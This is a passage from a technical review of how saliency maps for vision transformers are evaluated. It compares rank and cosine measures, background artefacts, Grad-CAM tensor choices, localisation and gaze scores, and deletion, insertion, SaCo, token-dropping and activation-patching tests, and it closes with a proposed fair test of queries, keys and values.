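The old and new maps from gradient-weighted rollout have almost no rank correlation, but their cosine similarity is so high that the method seems not to depend on the weights at all. The cosine is misleading because these maps are positive and nearly flat. For example, the maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 but rank the patches in opposite orders. After rescaling for display, they would look very different.

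Angelakis concludes that integrated gradients were the most sensitive to the weights on every measure. The table doesn't support this, because the top patches from integrated gradients overlapped more than those from two other methods. With 28 images, small differences between methods mean little.

Rank correlation can miss changes too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested the SplitLRP method by randomising the last three layers of a convolutional network. The rank correlation was about 1.00, but SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, fell to about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately leaves out SSIM and combines a rank correlation with a comparison of local edge directions. Its rank correlation uses absolute values, so it would not detect a reversal of every sign in a map. It seems safest to report several measures and show the maps.

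### Bright spots in the background

Some bright spots come from the high-norm background tokens that Darcet and colleagues described. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm patches still appeared in the background when the model grew to 7 billion parameters, and that four register tokens removed them. An alternative change to the attention mechanism left some in place. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* edits the activations of the neurons that create these tokens, so one can compare maps with and without them in an already trained model.

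Plotting the length of each token's vector beside the saliency map is a quick first check for artefacts. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) describes a length of 150 as the cut-off for high-norm tokens in work on DINOv2, but other models would need their own. The plot will not catch every artefact, because a token can receive a large attention weight without a long vector if its key matches the query. In the large DINOv2 model, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found a dominant bright spot in the attention map at a token whose vector was not unusually long.

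The supplement to *LeGrad* describes a different check for SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Every method tested highlighted the same background regions, whatever the image or prompt. Bousselham and colleagues therefore made a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and set the original map to zero wherever the second one exceeded 0.8. The second map helps find spots that don't depend on the prompt, but deleting them is riskier because the model may use those tokens for every prompt. Showing both maps would let readers see the correction.

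### Which tensor did the map come from?

Grad-CAM is a popular method designed for convolutional networks. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get one weight per channel, sums the channels using those weights, and sets negative results to zero. A convolutional layer has an obvious grid of features to use, but in a transformer the user has to choose a tensor.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined how papers make this choice. Their audit, from August 2026, started with about 550 candidates and found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. They sorted the papers by the justification given:

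| Justification | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified a transformer version or cited one as its basis | 26 |
| Cited a transformer version without clearly using it | 18 |
| Cited only a software library | 17 |
| Cited nothing | 13 |

The audit doesn't count how many of the 175 papers failed to name the tensor. It looks closely at the 13 that described a distinct transformer version, and 5 of those left the exact tensor unclear. The 13 were among the best-documented papers in the sample, so the problem is probably more common in the rest.

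Nobody can reproduce a Grad-CAM map without knowing which tensor it was computed from. Wall and colleagues list six candidates in each layer, including the attention matrix, the heads' outputs and the tokens at several points around the MLP. With 12 layers and two ways of averaging the gradients, a base-size ViT has 144 possible maps, before counting different ways of combining the heads. Two maps labelled "Grad-CAM" can therefore show different parts of the computation, since the attention matrix is computed from queries and keys alone, while the heads' outputs also depend on the values.

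Wall and colleagues made these maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer, where some maps were nearly blank because the classifier uses only the class token. An author who tries several maps and publishes the best-looking one may believe it confirms what the model does. To reproduce a map, a reader needs to know which tensor and layer were used, which score was differentiated, how the class token was treated, and how the heads and gradients were combined.

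*LeGrad* shows that these details also affect benchmarks. Bousselham and colleagues used layer 8 for Grad-CAM because it gave the best results. Including the class token when averaging the gradients raised the overlap with objects from 8.18 to 8.72. They report both choices, so others can repeat the comparison.

### Scoring maps against object outlines

Scoring maps against object outlines or boxes replaces a viewer's impression with a number. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) applies five general-purpose saliency methods to 11 image models, including a base-size and a large ViT. One of its scores, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the object's outline, where K is the number of pixels in the outlined area.

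A random map's expected score equals the share of the image that the outline covers. The table lists this share beside the base-size ViT's results. The classifier's AUC is 1 for perfect classification and 0.5 for guessing.

| Dataset | Classifier's AUC | Area inside outline | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID chest X-rays | 1.00 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.211 | 0.293 |
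| Cats and dogs | 1.00 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.350 | 0.343 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.83 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.023 |

The outlines in the last dataset average only 709 pixels, less than three ViT patches, which helps explain the near-zero scores. The scores for cats and dogs are more than ten times higher, but they are also poor compared with chance.

Cedro and Chlebus also propose a signed score, which averages the share of positive saliency inside the outline and the share of negative saliency outside it. A random signed map scores about 0.5, and most of the signed methods scored close to that. A uniform positive map scores half the fraction of the image inside the outline, or about 0.149, and the base-size ViT's Grad-CAM maps scored hardly better, at 0.155. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that Grad-CAM clearly beats the baseline on cats and dogs, but they set the baseline for maps without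 negative values at 0.

These Grad-CAM results may partly reflect the choice of tensor. Cedro and Chlebus used the tokens just before the last MLP, where the patch tokens can no longer affect a classifier that reads only the class token. The larger ViT's maps did not consistently score higher than the smaller one's. The study tested five methods, none of them designed for transformers, so it doesn't show how GAE or AttnLRP would have performed.

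Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a map is faithful to the model. If a model recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass and scores badly, while an edge detector that traces the cow scores well. This could realistically happen, since Vilas and colleagues found so much evidence for the class in the background. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate both the map and the model.

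### A threshold that reverses the ranking

Many scores require a mask, which means choosing how bright a patch must be to count as part of the object. Cui and colleagues showed in May 2026 how much this choice can matter. They compared GAE with their own method on the object detector DETR, using 5,000 COCO photographs. They first set each map's threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups that differ as much as possible, and then repeated the test at 0.3 times that threshold. The table gives the average precision (higher is better).

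| Method | Otsu's threshold | 0.3 times Otsu's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GAE | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, positive gradients | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| Cui and colleagues, absolute gradients | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Positive gradients with GAE's rescaling step | 13.2 | 7.3 |

GAE scores higher at the first threshold and lower at the second. Its rescaling of the encoder's map helps explain the difference. The rescaling makes each token's links to other tokens count as much, in total, as its link to itself. Cui and colleagues think this adds noise, but adding it to their own method raised the score from 11.6 to 13.2 (last row). Otsu's threshold seems to cut away too much of a clean map, leaving fragments of the object, whereas a more diffuse map keeps a larger region.

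The second threshold, 0.3, is not neutral either. Cui and colleagues chose it because it made the masks look most like the original maps, which they had already judged to be better for their own method. The highest precision in the experiment also came from Otsu's threshold. The reversal does show that a ranking at one threshold can depend on how a method spreads its scores. If a map's scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them leaves the order of the patches unchanged, but a patch at 0.6 drops to 0.36 and is left out of a mask that keeps scores above 0.5. Testing every threshold, or tuning one for each method on separate images, would make the comparison fairer.

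### Comparing maps with human attention

Maps can also be checked against human gaze, which *There is More to Attention* uses to test RFEM, a statistical filter for attention maps. RFEM runs rollout separately for each head instead of averaging the heads first. In each resulting matrix, it sets entries at least K standard deviations above the mean to 1 and the rest to 0. It then sums the filtered matrices, weighting each head by its largest original entry, and takes the class token's row. A class-specific version multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before the rollout.

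The filter makes the map look cleaner by removing weak background scores, but it can't restore what the attention weights left out. In the three-patch model, applying it to the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with K = 1 keeps only patch 1, although patch 2 contributes five times as much to the class score.

The tests used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings and 1,000 everyday scenes from SALICON. Gaze was recorded while people identified the architectural style of the buildings. For the SALICON scenes, people pointed with a mouse instead. The table gives the average correlation with the human maps.

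| Method | Buildings | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.550 |
| RFEM | 0.450 | 0.603 |
| RFEM with class gradients | 0.489 | 0.676 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.673 |

Filtering brought rollout closer to human attention on both datasets. A map that agrees less with human attention can still be about as faithful to the model. On the buildings, AttnLRP matched human gaze much less closely than the class-specific filter did, but scored almost the same on a perturbation test of faithfulness (0.90 against 0.92).

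People tend to look at faces and at the centre of a picture, so a map can match their gaze without reflecting the model's reasoning. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes baselines for these habits. Its LSTM models, which use an older recurrent design, matched human gaze better than its transformers did, but their attention also followed the image centre more closely. With the same ViT encoder, the LSTM's attention had a correlation of 0.41 with a simple centre map, compared with 0.21 for the transformer's. Some of the LSTM's advantage may therefore come from the centre bias it shares with people.

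Developers can also train a model's attention to match human gaze. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) added a training penalty for attention that differs from gaze, and the share of the model's ten most-attended patches that fell within the gaze area rose from 42% to 68%. Performance on the model's tasks also improved. But once a model has learned to imitate gaze, gaze is no longer an independent check on its attention maps.

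It is better to ask people to predict the model's behaviour from a map, as Zhao and colleagues did for CLIP, than to ask them whether the map looks right. A map of the model's mistakes can help people make those predictions even if it highlights something no person would look at.

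## Checking maps by removing or adding parts of the input

One way to test whether a model used the grass behind a cow is to remove the grass and run the model again. This gives more direct evidence than looking at a saliency map, which can't settle the question. Perturbation tests apply this to a whole map by removing parts of the input in the order of their scores. The method of removal matters, because greying out a patch, zeroing its value vector and deleting its token change different parts of the attention computation.

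### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two best-known tests. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels or patches from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace them with a constant colour in that order, a fixed fraction at a time, over K steps.
3. After each step k, record p_k, the model's probability for the class. The untouched image gives p_0.
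4. Compute the area under the resulting curve:

deletion = (1/K) Σ_k (p_(k−1) + p_k) / 2

A lower area is better, because the probability should drop sharply early on if the top-ranked pixels matter. Insertion starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in the same order and computes the same area, but a higher area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used blurring for insertion because an oval region of restored pixels on a plain background can look like a balloon to the classifier, and blurring reduces this problem. They used a constant colour for deletion because it removes more information than blurring, since a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings.

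Deletion can also start with the least relevant pixels, in which case a higher area under the curve is better. Chefer and colleagues' two ImageNet tests delete the most relevant pixels first in one and the least relevant first in the other, but record accuracy instead of probability.

Many papers also report the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average change in probability:

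AOPC = (1/K) Σ_k (p_0 − p_k)

A higher AOPC is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a lower AOPC is better when the least relevant are removed first. If AOPC and the deletion area are computed with the same images, fill, steps and probabilities, they add up to the same constant for every map, because every map starts from the same p_0 and ends at the same p_K. The two measures therefore rank maps identically, and AOPC adds no evidence beyond the deletion area.

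*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours sharp maps, because the score drops fastest if a few crucial patches are removed first, while insertion favours maps that also cover secondary evidence. It prefers deletion, which starts from the real image and so stays closer to it.

In work on text, comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing the selected words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, and lower is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The measures can also disagree about an image with redundant evidence. If two patches each contain enough evidence for the class, selecting one of them gives perfect sufficiency but no comprehensiveness,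 because either patch alone keeps the probability from falling.

### Tests that use the size of the scores

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), also uses their size. It picks many random sets S of pixels or patches, replaces each set with a fill, and compares the fall in probability with the sum of the map's scores φ_i:

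FC = corr_S ( Σ_(i in S) φ_i , p(x) − p(x without S) )

The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, argue that cumulative removal can't compare the top 10% of pixels with the bottom 10%, because the bottom 10% disappear only after everything else has gone. Their alternative is the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, or SaCo:

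1. Sort the pixels by score and cut them into K groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get s_i.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean colour and record the fall in probability.
4. For every pair with s_i ≥ s_j, add s_i − s_j if removing group i lowers the probability at least as much as removing group j, and subtract it otherwise.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences s_i − s_j.

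SaCo also lies between −1 and 1. Higher is better, and a random map should average zero.

In the three-patch model, with each patch as its own group and the class score in place of the probability, removing patch 2 lowers the score most and removing patch 3 raises it most. The attention map (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) wrongly ranks patch 1 above patch 2, which subtracts 0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and add 0.5 and 0.2, so SaCo is 0.4. The norms (0.06, 0.30, 0.40) give a SaCo of −0.29 because patch 3 has the largest norm. Squaring the attention weights lowers their SaCo to 0.23, even though their order stays the same.

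Wu and colleagues compared ten methods on three vision transformers. Under the older tests, random maps sometimes beat established methods, including AttCAT and Chefer's relevance method. Integrated gradients ranked best when the test removed the most relevant pixels first and worst when it removed the least relevant first. In one example, removing 30% of the pixels had already cut the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether a relevance map, an attention map or a random map set the order, so all three had a high AOPC.

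SaCo gave random maps scores near zero, but its own rankings depend on the number of groups. The table shows results for ImageNet.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Chefer's relevance method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |

With five groups, Chefer's relevance method is far ahead of AttCAT, but with twenty it is behind.

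With ten groups, multiplying attention by its gradient raised SaCo from 0.18 to 0.38 for last-layer maps and from 0.25 to 0.46 for maps that combined all layers. The gradient depends on the values, so these results fit the idea that using the values improves the maps. But the gradient also depends on the class and on everything computed after the head, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

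### What each kind of removal measures

In the three-patch model, zeroing patch j's value while keeping the attention weights fixed, as Value Zeroing does, lowers the class score by a_j g·v_j. For the three patches this gives 0.06, 0.30 and −0.20, which are exactly the value-path scores.

Removing the whole token also removes its key. The other weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a_j), so the class score becomes

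y′ = (y − a_j g·v_j) / (1 − a_j)

and the fall in the score is

y − y′ = a_j (g·v_j − y) / (1 − a_j)

These are the leave-one-out scores, −0.09, 0.36 and −0.24, which equal the softmax derivative dy/ds_j divided by 1 − a_j.

Patch 1 and any other patch with g·v_j between zero and y change sign because their attention goes to patches that are better for the class on average.

Changing how patches are removed can also change which of two maps scores better. The table gives the correlation between each map and the effects of removing one patch at a time.

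| Map | Zero the value | Remove the token |
|---|---|---|
| Value contributions (0.06, 0.30, −0.20) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Softmax derivative (−0.036, 0.252, −0.216) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The value map scores better than the derivative map, which includes the effect on attention, when the test zeroes values, but worse when the test removes tokens. A test that uses only the order of the patches gives both maps the same result, because both rank patch 2 first and patch 3 last.

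Filling a patch with grey has a different effect, because the grey patch is still a token with its own key and value. Suppose a grey patch with a value of zero replaces patch 1. If its key is 0, the exponentials are 1, 3 and 1, and the class score rises from 0.16 to 0.20. If its key is ln 16, the grey patch receives most of the attention and the score falls to 0.05. Patch 1 therefore seems to lower the class score in the first case and raise it in the second, depending only on how the model encodes grey.

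These formulas are exact only for one head with a linear readout. In a full ViT, the output also passes through normalisation, MLPs and later layers. Removing a token at the input changes the queries, keys and values of other tokens in later layers. Zeroing a token's value in one layer does not remove the information that other tokens received from that patch in earlier layers.

### Inputs unlike the training data

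The main objection to perturbation tests is that models are not trained on half-grey photographs. If the predicted probability drops sharply, the grey itself may be the cause, rather than the loss of evidence.

Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they removed 16-by-16-pixel patches by blacking them out. For a small ViT, they dropped the patches' tokens. With half the patches black, ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Most of the ViT's predictions stayed the same after large parts of the image were removed, and those that changed usually moved to a related class.

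They then tested maps from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions for partly masked images. For each network they compared four maps:

- the network's own map
- the map of an identical network trained with a different random seed
- the other architecture's map
- a random map

On ResNet, removing the top-ranked patches changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four maps, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from noise. On the ViT, removing the patches ranked highest by its own map had the largest effect, followed by the map from the other seed, while the ResNet and random maps had little effect.

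### Dropping tokens

A ViT accepts any number of tokens, so a test can delete a patch without choosing a fill. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, use this to make the maps themselves. For an image with 196 patches, their method (TIS) works as follows:

1. Run the model once and collect the activations of all patches in all layers.
2. Group these activation patterns into 1,024 clusters, each of which gives a score to every patch.
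3. For each cluster, keep the 98 patches with the highest scores. These make up one mask.
4. Run the model on only those 98 patches and the class token, and record the class probability. The patches drop out after the model has added the position vectors and before the first layer.
5. Score each patch by the average probability over all the masks that kept it.

Like TIS, the earlier method ViT-CX builds masks from patch activations, but it applies them to the image and so needs values to replace the masked pixels. In TIS, an omitted patch contributes no query, key or value at any layer. TIS therefore measures only the combined effect of all three projections.

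The study also shows how much the fill matters when the model stays the same. Englebert and colleagues compared 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and the table gives some of their results for a base-size DeiT.

| Method | Insertion, mean colour | Insertion, blur | Deletion, mean colour | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| ViT-CX | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
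| RISE | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Integrated gradients had the worst insertion score of all 11 methods when the missing pixels were filled with the mean colour, and the best when they were blurred. On the base-size ViT, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.69. Integrated gradients produce maps of scattered pixels. In one deletion test, removing such pixels sharply lowered the class probability, although the bird in the photograph was still easy to see. This may reveal a weakness of the model more than the evidence it normally uses.

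Insertion minus deletion is a useful summary if both tests use the same fill. A random order then scores zero on average, because adding a random 30% of the pixels and deleting a random 70% produce the same kind of image. Rollout scored −0.04 with the mean colour as the fill, which is no better than a random order. If the two tests use different fills, zero is no longer the score expected from a random order.

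Another choice is whether to record the class probability or the class score. The model gave a photograph labelled "kite" a probability of 0.998 for bald eagle and 0.0004 for kite, and the TIS map for "kite" highlighted the background. This is probably because hiding the bird weakens the evidence for bald eagle, so the probability of every other class can rise. Recording the score instead, by removing the final softmax, moved the highlight to the bird but made the maps less specific to the class.

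*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. This claim is too strong, because a standard ViT is trained only on complete images. When half the tokens are removed, the remaining ones get about twice as much attention on average, and their position vectors still show which patches are missing. Darcet and colleagues also found that some models store information about the whole image in background patches, so removing such a patch may lower the class score even if that part of the image is irrelevant. Jain and colleagues describe the bias as substantially reduced in some parts of their paper and as eliminated in others, but their results support the weaker claim.

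### Retraining the model

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new model on the altered training images. The values that fill the removed pixels in the test images therefore also appear in the training images. A larger fall in test accuracy indicates a better map.

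Retraining doesn't directly test what the original model used, because the new model may learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. If the original model recognises cows by their heads, a map that highlights the head is faithful. But a new model trained with the heads removed can learn to recognise cows by their legs, so accuracy may hardly fall. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. ROAR also requires training a new model for every method and every fraction of removed pixels.

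Jain and colleagues tried a simpler version, retraining each network once with a random half of the patches missing. The ResNet then kept its predictions through the removal of many more patches, while the ViT that dropped the missing patches' tokens behaved almost as before. They conclude that such a ViT does not need retraining. This removes the main reason for using ROAR on vision transformers, although they removed patches at random, and removal guided by a saliency map follows a pattern.

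### Patching internal representations

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, intervene inside the model instead. They argue that deleting a patch underestimates redundant evidence, and that a patch inserted alone into a blank image can't play the role it had in the full photograph. Their method, CAAP, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the photograph and on a blank white image, and save the hidden vectors from both runs.
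2. For one patch, take the photograph's vectors for the 3-by-3 block of patches around it.
3. Put these vectors into the blank image's run, from the first layer to two thirds of the way through the model.
4. Let the class token read the result, and use its output for the target class as the patch's score.

Each copied vector comes with both its key and its value, so CAAP tests these two projections together. The class token computes its own query during the forward pass. CAAP gives each patch its own class token, so it can compute all the scores in parallel in a single run.

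The table shows insertion minus deletion, in percentage points, for four large models. Libra IxG+ is a form of gradient-times-input with corrected gradients.

| Method | ViT | CLIP | DINOv2 | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −11.6 | 4.8 | 10.9 | −5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| ViT-CX | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

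CAAP did best on three of the four models. Inserting the same 3-by-3 block as pixels worked less well, with a deletion score of 55.6 on the ViT compared with 42.7 for CAAP (lower is better). Whether the blank image was black, white, noisy or the mean colour made little difference. Results were best when patching stopped in the middle layers and got worse when it continued into later ones.

Izadi and colleagues, however, still evaluated the maps CAAP makes by filling pixels with a constant colour for deletion and with blur for insertion, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies to their results. The copied vectors also contain information from the rest of the photograph, because attention had already mixed the patches when the model computed them. A high score shows that the vector at a position is useful for the class, but some of the evidence in it may have come from other parts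 of the photograph.

### Thirteen methods on eight models

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether results from convolutional networks also hold for transformers. Their benchmark runs ResNet-50 and seven transformers with different kinds of attention on 1,000 photographs.

The clearest failure to transfer was in locating objects. The table shows how often a map's brightest point fell inside the object's bounding box. A random point would fall inside it 61% of the time.

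| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the methods was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention without a softmax. High scores on this test can also mislead. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map lay inside the object's exact outline, no method they tested scored above 0.60, and Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B fell to 0.51.

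Faithfulness correlation hardly separated the methods. The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a test across the eight models showed no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57). The test covered 11 methods and left out rollout and AttnLRP, the two designed for transformers, because neither works on ResNet.

The settings probably explain much of this result. Each run changed 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. If these were spread at random, about one pixel changed in each ViT patch, which would remove almost no evidence and affect every patch about equally. Each image also had only 20 runs. A correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the typical standard deviation between images in the benchmark was 0.234, so the measure was mostly noise for a single image. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings. The number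 of pixels is the default in a common software library, but the library's default number of runs is 100.

They also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which penalises signed methods. In the three-patch model, taking absolute values changes the value contributions to (0.06, 0.30, 0.20), and their correlation with the effects of zeroing the values falls from 1.00 to 0.39.

Faithfulness correlation can still detect differences between two versions of the same method. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) added features from a sparse autoencoder to GAE and tested both versions on three datasets. The additions raised faithfulness correlation by 9.7–43.0% and SaCo by 10.5–34.8%, and improved results on a pixel-removal test by 1.8–10.8%. All three improvements were statistically significant on one dataset, and two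 of the three were significant on each of the other datasets. Percentages can make a small gain look large when the original score is close to zero, but this kind of comparison is a better way to find out whether a change helps.

### A fair test of queries, keys and values

Most published comparisons change several things at once. TokenTM adds value norms together with class gradients and a new way of combining layers, and DAVE drops the query-key path but also averages over rotated images. A fair test of whether queries, keys or values improve a map would isolate each one:

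1. Choose the model, the images and the target class before making any maps. Leave the trained model unaltered, and include images that it misclassifies.
2. Use the same layers, the same treatment of heads and signs, and the same way of combining layers for every map. Adding up the layers is simplest.
3. Start with the value term v·dy/dv, then add the key term, then the query term. Also test each term alone, because the order of addition may matter. Fix the constant that all keys can share in advance, and repeat the test with another constant.
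4. Remove patches in several ways, and report each separately.
5. Remove patches one at a time as well as cumulatively, with the most relevant first and with the least relevant first.
6. Include several random orders and an order that starts at the image centre, since photographers usually put the object there.
7. Compare the maps image by image, and give an uncertainty interval for the average difference.

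In the last layer of a ViT, only the class token's query affects the prediction, so the query term for patches needs testing in earlier layers.

The fourth step matters because some removals favour one kind of map by design:

| Removal | What it changes directly | Map with a built-in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the value, hold the weights fixed | Values | Value term |
| Replace the key with the average key, keep the value | Attention weights | Key term |
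| Drop the token | Attention weights and values | Neither term alone |
| Fill with grey or blur | Both, plus whatever the fill adds | Depends on the fill |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should be justified by what the explanation is meant to show and how people will use it. Zeroing values is the right test for a map meant to show which patches supplied content, while dropping the token is closer for a map meant to show what would happen without a patch. An improvement under token dropping would be the most convincing evidence that keys add something to a value map, because it can't come simply from testing the keys on themselves.

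The sample size determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose the difference in deletion area between two maps has a standard deviation of 0.10 across images. With 100 images, the 95% interval for the mean difference is about ±0.020, and with 1,000 it is about ±0.006. Grad-ECLIP's loosened weights improved deletion on ImageNet by 0.008, which would be detectable only with the larger sample. Using more images makes the estimate more precise for the model tested, but the test must be repeated on other models to show whether the result holds for them.
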